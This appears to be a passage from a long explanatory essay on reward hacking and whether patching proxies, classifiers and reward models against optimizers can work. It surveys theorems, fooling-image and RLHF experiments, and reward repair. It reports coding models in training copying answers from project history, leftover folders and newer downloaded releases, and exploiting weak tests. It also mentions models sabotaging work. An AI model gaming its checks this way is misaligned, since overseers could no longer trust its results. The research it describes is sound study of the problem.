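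One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other two, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer those two clean. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse choice above a better one. It still overlooks the kitchen, but its only possible errors are scoring two equally good choices differently and scoring two choices the same when one is better.

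The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot may choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first has the higher expected proxy score (0.6 against 0) but the lower true value (0.6 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this always happens when the set of policies contains an *open* subset, which is roughly a group in which the designers could slightly adjust any policy's probabilities, in any direction, without leaving the group. The theorem, as restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), is that a proxy and a true reward function are hackable on any such set unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

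A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later actions counting for less. The proxy and the true reward therefore each increase fastest in one direction in the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ at all, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. The policies just before and after that step are the pair that makes the proxy hackable.

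The theorem usually still applies after patching. If designers ban some policies and the remaining ones include an open subset, the proxy is still hackable unless it ranks the remaining policies exactly as the true reward does. The same is true if designers consider only policies that are close to optimal on the proxy, because that set also contains an open subset. Under these conditions, a finite number of patches meets the stricter standard only if the last patch makes the proxy's ranking exactly right.

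Skalse and colleagues also found an exception for finite sets of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* slightly corrects their statement of it. For any true reward function, some proxy is not hackable, ranks the policies differently from the true reward, and doesn't give them all the same value. The original statement required only that two of the policies behave differently. But with only two policies, a proxy either ranks them correctly, reverses their order or gives them the same value, so no proxy has all three properties. The corrected statement requires that the policies' frequencies, plotted as points, do not all lie on one line.

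The exception is of limited use to designers. The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies that had different values first have the same value. This shows that a safe simplification exists, but someone who doesn't know the true reward can't carry out the procedure.

### Hackable does not mean catastrophic

The definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely the optimizer is to encounter it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. A policy that solves climate change would score badly on the robot's proxy and very well by human standards, which makes the proxy hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to find such a policy. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

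If almost every realistic proxy is hackable, designers can't use the label to identify the dangerous ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. It applies to a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is that of a careful human cleaner and has a true value of 10, the best possible policy has a value of 32, and the policy that maximizes the proxy has a value of 30. The proxy ranks the last policy above the best one, but it isn't hackable in this sense because 30 is higher than 10.

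Tolerating small errors can also make a guarantee possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is mainly about errors in an AI's predictions, which can reverse the ranking of two policies even when its goal is correct. On rich sets of policies, such reversals are as unavoidable as hacking. But suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and designers tolerate reversals of up to 1 point. Larger reversals are then impossible if the AI looks fewer than about 100 steps ahead and its probabilities for the next step are never wrong by more than 0.0001.

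Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the set of policies or limit the optimization, for instance with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best. This is sensible when the quality of the proxy is unknown. But the theorem gives no estimate of how bad the misranked policies are, so it doesn't show that a patched proxy will lead to disaster.

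### When an omission has unlimited cost

Showing that a bad proxy leads to a large loss requires assumptions about what the proxy omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a world in which a person values several attributes. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and the robot's proxy includes only some of the attributes.

Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. The earlier example with five ingredients of a good life followed this pattern.

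The minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions for the loss to be unlimited. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (In their terms, for any given utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is *compact*.) This typically holds if each attribute, as it increases, adds less and less utility for the resources it takes. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, optimizing the proxy pushes the person's utility below any given level.

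Suppose an AI manages a household's money and aims to maximize comfort. Comfort and savings together can't exceed 10 units, but savings can fall below 0 if the household borrows. The first five units of each are worth 1 point apiece, and each further unit is worth half a point. Each unit of debt subtracts 1 point. The household starts with five units of each.

| Credit limit | Comfort | Savings | True value |
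|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI acts | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| No borrowing | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 110 | −100 | −42.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | −1,000 | −492.5 |

The proxy is the same in every row. The omission makes the household lose a quarter of its original value when it cannot borrow, and ruins it when it has a large credit limit. A patch that forbids borrowing would therefore prevent most of the harm without a full account of what the household values. But the designers can set such a limit only for an attribute they have thought of.

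The model also assumes that resources are always scarce, so anything the proxy omits competes for them with what it includes. That assumption fails in Pan and colleagues' aeroplane game, where longer survival usually raised the true score too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a more encouraging result about repeated patching. Suppose the household starts with one unit of comfort and nine of savings, for a value of 8. If the AI maximizes comfort as a proxy, the value rises to 10, when there are five units of each, and then falls. If someone replaces the proxy or stops the AI when the value reaches 10, the household keeps the whole gain.

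They prove that such updates can guarantee steady improvement if, at each update, the person chooses the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes require. The AI must also not waste resources or interfere with the updates, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might waste resources, the only guarantee against loss is to switch it off immediately.

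So a proxy can be incomplete at every stage and still do good, as long as someone keeps correcting it. For "person", the condition most in doubt is choosing the right attributes, because the designers may not know that the suffering of deleted models of Fred has become the most important thing the AI's goal omits.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) claims that reward hacking is inevitable under any evaluation that covers only part of what matters. It adapts Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic theory about workers who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure.

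In the model, a task has *N* dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and honesty, and the evaluation covers *K* of them, where *K* < *N*. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all *N*, with diminishing returns in each. The *alignment gap* λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than its designers' aims. If a dimension's true weight is *w* and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r*, the agent acts as if the weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*. An unmeasured dimension earns no reward, so its weight is only (1 − λ)*w*.

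Proposition 1 is that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions and achieves less true value than it could have. In the proof, the ratio of a dimension's effective weight to its true weight is exactly 1 − λ if the dimension is unmeasured and higher if it is measured. The agent therefore moves effort from unmeasured dimensions to measured ones, away from the best division.

For example, suppose there are three equally important dimensions, and the evaluation measures only the first two, giving each a weight of 1. The agent has 3 units of effort to divide, and output in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is one unit each, for a total value of 3. The agent, however, divides its effort in proportion to the square of each dimension's effective weight. With a gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the third dimension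 gets a quarter as much effort as each of the others.

| Alignment gap | Effort on each measured dimension | Effort on the unmeasured one | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 0.015 | 2.57 |
| Close to 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.45 |

The distortion lowers the total by at most about 18%, even when the agent ignores the third dimension. The loss would be much larger if value were fragile and depended on the *product* of the three outputs. At a gap of 0.9, the same division of effort would give a product of about 0.18, compared with 1 for an equal division. Inevitable distortion can therefore cause either a minor loss or a disaster, depending on how the dimensions combine.

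Wang and Huang's proof needs more than its stated assumptions, which they say no alignment researcher should deny. They treat any evaluation that produces a single score as covering one dimension, because a single number can't convey all the details of an agent's work. But suppose a teacher gives an essay one mark that weights accuracy, clarity and originality exactly as they deserve. A student who maximizes the mark then writes the best essay, because the mark ranks essays correctly even though it discards information. Distortion follows only if the score omits some dimension or gives it the wrong weight.

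The proof also assumes that the best plan puts some effort into every dimension. If one dimension is so important that the best plan puts all the effort into it, and the evaluation measures that dimension, the agent may follow the best plan exactly.

The proposition also doesn't show that patching must fail. If each patch adds one missing dimension to the evaluation with the right weight, the designers in this model need only *N* − *K* patches. In the example above, one patch removes the whole loss. Wang and Huang accept that their result doesn't apply once the evaluation covers everything, though they think such coverage is unrealistic outside areas such as formal verification, where a program can check a mathematical proof.

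The stronger argument is that *N*, the number of quality dimensions, grows with the number of tools an agent can use. Each tool adds a dimension, and so may each pair of tools, because the output of one can be the wrong input for another. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. Designers who can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. In general, coverage falls towards zero unless the evaluation budget grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools (Proposition 2). One broad patch might still cover many pairs at once, for example a rule against passing private data from any tool to any other.

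Proposition 1 doesn't imply that hacking gets steadily worse as coverage falls, although Wang and Huang draw that conclusion. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important dimensions with the same square-root returns, and the evaluation measures ten of them. With an alignment gap of 0.5, the loss is about 0.5%, compared with nearly 4% when the evaluation measures two dimensions out of three. The agent neglects the 990 unmeasured dimensions relative to the other ten, but the loss is small because it treats the 990 alike and they make up nearly all of the task. This is reassuring only if the agent shares its designers' aims wherever the evaluation gives no reward, as the model assumes.

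### When patches are evidence

In the counting arguments above, a patch removes a region and has no effect outside it. If the designers also use each rejected case as evidence about where the boundary lies, learning theory gives much smaller numbers.

Suppose a learner sees options one at a time, predicts whether each is acceptable, and then learns the correct answer. It starts with a finite set *H* of possible definitions, one of which is right. The *halving algorithm* predicts whatever most of the remaining definitions imply, then discards every definition that implied the wrong answer. Each time the algorithm makes a mistake, it discards at least half of the remaining definitions. As *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) explains, it therefore makes at most log₂|*H*| mistakes. With a million definitions, that is at most 19.

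How useful this guarantee is depends on which definitions *H* contains. If the designers allow every possible way of sorting the 9,765,625 cells into acceptable and unacceptable, *H* contains 2⁹⁷⁶⁵⁶²⁵ definitions and the guarantee permits 9,765,625 mistakes, which is no better than patching each cell. The saving comes entirely from assuming that most of these definitions are wrong.

By the same arithmetic, the complexity of value makes patching slow but doesn't make the number of patches infinite. There are 2ᵇ definitions that are *b* bits long, so even if welfare has no short definition and a correct one would fill a 500-page book, or roughly 8 million bits, the halving algorithm would make at most about 8 million mistakes.

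*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the halving algorithm works only if *H* is finite and that it has to consult every remaining definition before each prediction, which is infeasible with 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ definitions.

For infinite sets, the relevant number is the *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force if they choose each option and always declare the learner's prediction wrong, but must leave at least one definition in *H* that fits all the answers so far. According to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020), the computer scientist Nick Littlestone proved that no learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than this, and described an algorithm that never makes more.

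Suppose that at most five of infinitely many options are unacceptable. There are infinitely many possible lists of exceptions, but the Littlestone dimension is 5. A learner that calls every option acceptable until it learns otherwise makes at most five mistakes, so an ordinary list of patches is the best possible method in this case.

Suppose instead that doses between 0 and 1 are harmful above some exact limit. This rule is very simple, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite. The opponent can ask about 0.5, declare the learner wrong, ask about the midpoint of the half that could still contain the limit, and continue forever. So the number of patches a concept needs depends on more than its complexity. In practice, designers might stop once the remaining interval is too small to matter.

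Such opponents are a worst case. If the options instead come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small region, a learner can keep its average error low even for rules like the dose limit. But an optimizer is more like the opponent, because it concentrates on whichever options score highest. If the score rises with the dose, it will keep proposing doses close to the highest one the learner permits, even though it isn't designed to make the learner wrong.

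These guarantees also depend on the method. Designers who patch a definition usually look for one new definition that fits all the cases so far, rather than taking a vote among all the candidates. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) studies a learner that can obtain only one fitting definition at a time. If the Littlestone dimension is *d*, such a learner may make at least 2ᵈ mistakes. For a dimension of 19, that is at least 524,288 mistakes instead of 19.

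The assumption that *H* contains a correct definition is even harder to satisfy for "person" or "welfare". If the concept is vague, some cases have no correct answer to learn. If the designers' judgments about populations conflict in the way Arrhenius's theorem describes, no ranking can fit all of them. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes such theorems as a reason to give AI systems uncertain objectives instead of one exact ranking.

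If *H* contains no correct definition, the most we can expect from a learner is that it does nearly as well as the best definition in *H*. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) cites a proof that, over *T* rounds, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than √(*dT*/8) extra mistakes on average. With *d* = 20 and a million rounds, that is about 1,600 extra mistakes. Unlike the limit of 19, this number grows the longer the system runs.

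### If one mistake is irreversible

A limit of 19 mistakes is excellent for a spam filter. But if each mistake has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of getting through all 19 safely is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. In their model, an agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking.

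Their first theorem shows that unless the agent keeps asking the mentor in a fixed share of situations forever, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. Like the argument about cells, the proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that an answer about one gives no information about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough situations the risks add up to near certainty.

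Their second theorem shows that the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known set with a finite Littlestone dimension. This also requires *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent follows its learned policy in familiar situations and asks for help when a situation is too unlike those it has asked about before.

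With many dimensions, this may take a very long time. In *n* dimensions, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)), where *T* is the number of situations. In ten dimensions, halving that limit therefore takes about two million (2²¹) times as many situations. An agent might do better than the guarantee, but nobody can rely on that in advance.

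*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to worlds that the agent's own actions can change permanently. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent can earn nearly as much reward as it should, and need its mentor less and less, without starting again after a mistake.

Both positive results replace trial and error with advice, so they require a mentor who already knows what is safe. A surgeon can often tell a robot beforehand which incision to avoid. But designers may have no reliable way to say whether a scrambled program is a person, or whether a paused mind is still alive. If they answer wrongly, local generalization would spread the mistake to every similar case.

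## What has happened when classifiers and reward functions were patched repeatedly?

An early attempt to patch a game's rules against an optimizer failed. In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a science-fiction wargame in which players design fleets within a budget. His program Eurisko had tested designs in simulated battles, while Lenat weeded out its poorer ideas. It settled on a large number of small, slow, heavily armoured ships, and won. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to make a fleet's mobility count. Lenat later recalled that Eurisko's damaged ships then sank themselves, which raised the mobility of the remaining fleet, and it won again. He withdrew after the organizers said they would stop holding the tournament if he came back.

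The story fits the mechanism well. The organizers presumably wanted faster ships, but a fleet could also become more mobile by losing its slowest ones. But the story involves only one rule change, and Lenat's help makes it hard to say how much the program contributed to the second victory. Later experiments repeated the cycle under controlled conditions.

### Images that fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) patched two neural networks that classify images. One recognized handwritten digits and was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small grey images. The other sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

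An evolutionary algorithm searched for images that each network would classify with high confidence. It kept the best image so far for every class, randomly changed a copy of one, and replaced the old image whenever the copy scored higher. Most results were abstract patterns that no person would recognize, though many contained some feature of the class, such as the orange of a starfish against blue water or the grid of buttons on a remote control. In many images with repeated elements, deleting some of the repeats slightly lowered the network's confidence. The algorithm could therefore raise an image's score by adding more buttons than any real remote control has, which is a small-scale example of edge instantiation.

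The obvious patch is to train the network on its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for "fooling images", filled it with evolved images, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. Then they evolved more images to fool the new network.

On MNIST they retrained the network 14 times, adding 6,000 fooling images to the training set in the first round and 1,000 in each later round. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The original network's median confidence in the images evolved against it was 99.99%, and the last retrained network's was 99.15%. Twelve of the 14 retrained networks had a median above 97%, and the other two had medians of 73% and 76%. The 73% median came after the third retraining, so someone who had stopped there might have thought that the patches were starting to work. After the next retraining, the median was back at 98%.

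The ImageNet result was very different. A single retraining, with 9,000 fooling images, reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. (On photographs that it classified correctly, the original network's median confidence was 86.7%, so the fooling images had been about as convincing as real ones.)

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how they made the images. In both experiments, a small program generated each image by computing every pixel's shade or colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Such patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To test this, they showed the retrained ImageNet network 70 pictures from PicBreeder, a website where people use the same kind of program to breed recognisable pictures. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class, though it had never seen pictures like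 these.

So the successful patch covered far more than its examples, because the network had learned to recognize the image generator's style. This worked against new images from that generator, but it also put recognizable pictures in the fooling class, and it may not help against images made in other ways. A method that adjusted the pixels directly also reached 99.99% confidence against the original network, but the retraining experiment did not include it.

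The main hypothesis in "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" is that a classifier of this kind divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so each class receives a region much larger than the one its real examples occupy. This also helps explain why retraining on fooling images failed on MNIST. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the space has 784 dimensions, and a few thousand fooling images may mark only a small part of the excess region.

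Requiring agreement between several networks didn't solve the problem either. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three ImageNet networks with different designs, an evolutionary algorithm still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Retraining a reward model on a chatbot's latest answers

Many developers train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a *reward model* to give the preferred answers higher scores. The usual formula sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(R_B − R_A)), where R is an answer's score, so a one-point lead corresponds to a probability of 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If they train it for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers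 get worse, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

A common remedy is to collect new comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the chatbot again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process, each adding comparisons of answers to 1,000 instructions. They used a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to measure the true quality of the answers. The reward models they trained were about a hundredth of that size or slightly larger.

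Over-optimization shrank over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the chatbot's answers had moved far enough from the original model's. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at those distances. Training the reward model on all the comparisons from every round worked better than training it on only the newest comparisons, or on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. Designers who patch a learned concept therefore seem to do better if they keep the old examples and add the new ones.

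The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth with every method Wolf and colleagues used. In every round, the reward model's scores were close to the gold scores for answers like those it was trained on, but the scores diverged again as the chatbot's answers became less like them.

Four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining error would eventually disappear. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues consider under what conditions the process would converge to a reward model that stays the same after another round of training a chatbot against it and retraining it on the chatbot's answers. An existing theorem guarantees rapid convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the chatbot's answers. That condition generally fails, because a small change in the rewards can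 make a completely different strategy the best one. The process might still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The results also depended on where each round of training started. They improved from round to round if training always began from the original model. When each round continued from the previous round's chatbot, the chatbot over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with newer reward models. One reason was that its answers had become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the old and new chatbots helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

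In Arbital's story, the AI adopts its new goal as soon as the programmers make the edit. But a trained chatbot may keep habits it learned under the old reward, so its developers have to correct the chatbot as well as the reward model.

### Training an attacker to find the faults first

In iterated RLHF, developers learn about a fault in the reward model when the chatbot exploits it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to look for these faults in advance.

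The attacker is rewarded for writing an answer that scores high on the target reward model and low on a second reward model. Its reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, provided that R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same question. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 2 on the target and −1 on the second model gets a reward of 12. An answer that scores 3 on both is probably just a good answer, and it gets −27.

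The attacker was very successful against three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that its answer was the worse of the pair in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they examined. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the question, another to answers with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then tested the patch on smaller reward models of their own. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above the attacker's, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and further rounds brought little gain. In the experiments with real preference data, chatbots trained with the patched reward model stayed better than the original model for two to three times as many training steps as chatbots trained with an ordinary one.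 Their peak quality improved only slightly in the simulated experiments, so the patches mainly delayed the decline. The procedure took three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

Two rounds of patches appear to have worked much better than the 14 unsuccessful rounds on MNIST, but the result concerns only one kind of attacker. That attacker depends on the second reward model to recognize a bad answer, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss an answer that both reward models overrate. The decline after longer chatbot training suggests that some faults remained. Adding more than about 1,000 of the attacker's answers also made the resulting chatbots worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar. Designers therefore can't make up for a narrow search by adding more examples of what it finds.

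### Correcting a reward function that someone wrote by hand

Designers who already have a written proxy may want to keep it rather than learn a new one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Preference-Based Reward Repair, which learns a correction and adds it to the proxy. After round *t*, the new reward is r̂ₜ₊₁ = r̂_proxy + gₜ, where the correction gₜ is a neural network trained on all the comparisons so far.

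In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. If the original proxy ranked two behaviours as the judge did, training aims to keep the correction close to zero for both. If the proxy ranked them the wrong way round, training favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. These preferences weaken over time in case the original proxy was wrong in some other way. The method is an automated version of adding penalties, although the correction can also affect behaviour that the judge has never seen.

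The authors tested it on four tasks that Pan and colleagues had used to study faulty proxies.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Behaviour before the repair | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | It leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict restrictions even when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | It puts the cost of treatment first | Low costs at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
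| Controlling cars that join a motorway | It rewards average speed | Cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Every tomato looks watered from the sprinkler's square | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

The repaired rewards produced better behaviour than the reference policy on all four tasks. The method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. After two rounds, it already did much better than the alternatives on every task except traffic, where it matched the best of them.

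The tomato task shows why some of the competing methods failed. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward function learned from scratch avoided the sprinkler loophole but created a new one. It rewarded the agent for being on any square with a tomato, because the judge had always preferred visiting more tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

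Another rival method corrected the written proxy but compared the agent's attempts only with each other. All these attempts headed for the sprinkler, and the judge preferred those that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for the few squares on those routes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. The reference policy helps by showing the judge behaviour from outside the region the agent already favours. Even a randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well, apparently because it also visited other situations.

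However, the written proxy has to contain some useful information. The method did not recover near-optimal behaviour in the tomato task when it started with a random reward function.

### What the repair guarantees

The paper also proves that if the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true standard.

Since the policy has not changed, the judge has already compared it with the reference policy, and the repaired reward matches the judge's verdicts. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so it scores at least as high as the reference policy under that reward. The judge must therefore have ranked it at least as high too.

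This requires a judge who never makes a mistake and who compares behaviours by how far each falls short of the best possible one. The comparisons must cover everything either policy might do, and the repaired reward must agree with all of them. The experiments did not meet all these conditions, because the simulated judge sometimes made mistakes and it compared behaviours by their total reward instead.

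A policy that has stopped changing may also be far from the best one. Suppose an agent has four options, and the reference policy always chooses C. The numbers are invented, but the example has the same structure as one in the paper.

| Option | Original proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C (reference) | 3 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 6 |

The agent first chooses A. The judge prefers C, so the correction lowers A's score below 3. The agent then chooses B, which the judge prefers to C. The proxy already ranked B above C, so it needs no further correction, and the agent never tries D. The agent does better than the reference policy, as the theorem guarantees, but misses the best option. If the true values of B and D were swapped, a single comparison would have been enough to find the best option.

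The guarantee is a version of the claim that no bad option is selected if the reference policy is acceptable. The policy may still keep changing, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is random. It also applies only to the current set of options.

Longer training can expose new faults even when the task stays the same. When new agents were trained on the repaired rewards for longer than the agents used during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for a fixed task, but it limits the reward to roughly the amount of optimization it was patched for.

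### Patching the tests that train coding agents

Language model developers now run the patch cycle on a much larger scale when they train models to write software. In a typical training task, they give a model a program with a known bug and reward the model if its solution passes a set of tests. The tests are a proxy for the intended concept, a correct solution.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the developers audited their training tasks beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environment code during the run. According to the paper, the real test of the tasks came during training, when increasingly capable systems were trying to maximize the reward. Some tasks leaked the answer. One public set of tasks revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's stored history. Other tasks were broken, with an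 empty problem statement or a missing program, so not all of the 305 fixes addressed exploits.

*Maco-RL* (2026) found that its models copied solutions from several sources. On one task, a model looked up the correct solution in the project's history. On another, it copied finished code from a folder left over from building the program. On a third, it recovered the missing code from a parallel folder. The developers removed all these sources, along with installed copies of the target programs, and protected the test files from changes.

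The general rule in these cases is that the model must not have access to a copy of the answer. The developers could state this rule easily, but to enforce it they had to find every copy. Removing the copies from the computer may not be enough if the model can use the internet. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a case in which a model obtained a newer version of a project to reconstruct a fix missing from the older version it had to repair. In another case, it found a newer release to download and compare with its own copy.

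Xiaomi's developers therefore cleaned up the training environments, screened them for known and new exploits, and audited the model's behaviour throughout training. They also gave the model examples in which it reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues from the task description. These examples are meant to change the model's tendency to look for shortcuts, so they might help with exploits that nobody has listed. Changing that tendency could matter even after developers close a loophole. *Avalon-M1* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learned to exploit coding tasks also behaved worse elsewhere, for example by sabotaging work.

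### How many exploits remain?

Another option is to repair the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an attacker first writes an incorrect solution that passes the existing tests, and a language model then writes a new test to block it. Before accepting the new test, the system checks that it isn't so broad that it rejects the known correct solution, or so narrow that it still passes the incorrect one.

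The audit found that 19.4% of 873 recorded attempts from one coding model's training data had passed their tests even though the solution behaved differently from the correct one in a case that the task description mentioned. Some of these may have been honest mistakes that the tests failed to catch. Training would still reward them, so whether a mistake was honest matters less to the developers.

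These figures don't show how often current models will exploit a well-patched environment, or whether developers fix exploits faster than models find new ones. But the rise in reward hacking on SWE-Bench Pro, described earlier, suggests that more capable models can find exploits in tasks that seemed sound when weaker models attempted them.

Simulations of rules show that the number of patches needed to close a loophole is a poor measure of how persistent it is. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compares loopholes that models found through reinforcement learning with loopholes found by evolving prompts. Both kinds needed a similar number of separate patches on average, but the loopholes from reinforcement learning survived markedly longer when the simulated authorities kept adding to a shared set of rules. A count based on a fixed list of patches can therefore underestimate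 how well an optimizer adapts as the list grows.

### Who supplies the correct verdict?

Every experiment since Eurisko needed a way to recognize a failure. With digit classifiers, a person can see that an abstract pattern isn't a handwritten 3. Wolf and colleagues had a gold reward model, and the code auditors had a known correct solution for each bug. In the reward-repair experiments, a computer generated the judge's verdicts from the true reward, because thousands of expert comparisons would have been too expensive.

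Even on these tasks, the verdicts were not always reliable. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked one of the leading reward models, human judges considered the attack successful in 83% of cases. With two language models as judges, the rates were 71% and 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's answers may have fooled the language models too. A developer who relied on the model with the 24% rate would have missed most of the faults that people could see.

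The opposite error was possible in the code audit. When the attacker did not see the correct solution, it often reproduced that solution by accident, and 28 of its 91 apparent exploits were correct. Without a known solution to compare the apparent exploits with, the auditors might have written tests that blocked correct answers.

Doubling the noise in the simulated judge's comparisons also made the repaired reward work less well in the tomato task. A pair that the judge had ranked correctly 90% of the time now came out right only 75% of the time. A slight increase in noise had made no difference.

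None of these experiments targeted "person" or "welfare", and those concepts have no gold model or known solution. A developer who wanted to add hedonium to a training set would first need it labeled as an exploit or a success. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could give it opposite labels even if both understood the example, and the retrained system would learn whichever label the developer chose.

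## What has happened when legislators patched lists of banned things?

Arbital supports its argument about AI by pointing to people who obey only the letter of the law and switch to something similar when something is banned. It concedes that people are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms, and it gives no historical cases. Drug control can supply some, because public agencies record both the bans and the drugs that appear afterwards.

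The drug market has many producers rather than a single optimizer. They try out different substances, and the ones that sell well at an acceptable legal risk spread. Buyers pay for a drug's effect, but most drug laws identify a drug by its chemical make-up. A producer can therefore look for a different substance with a similar effect, as the AI in Arbital's story does when it moves from heroin to cocaine.

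### Lists of named substances

The simplest kind of drug law names each substance it bans, and such lists can grow very long. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which bans some drugs by name and others by chemical family, covers over 500 *new psychoactive substances*, according to the Home Office (2018). These are mainly synthetic drugs, many of which imitate older illegal ones.

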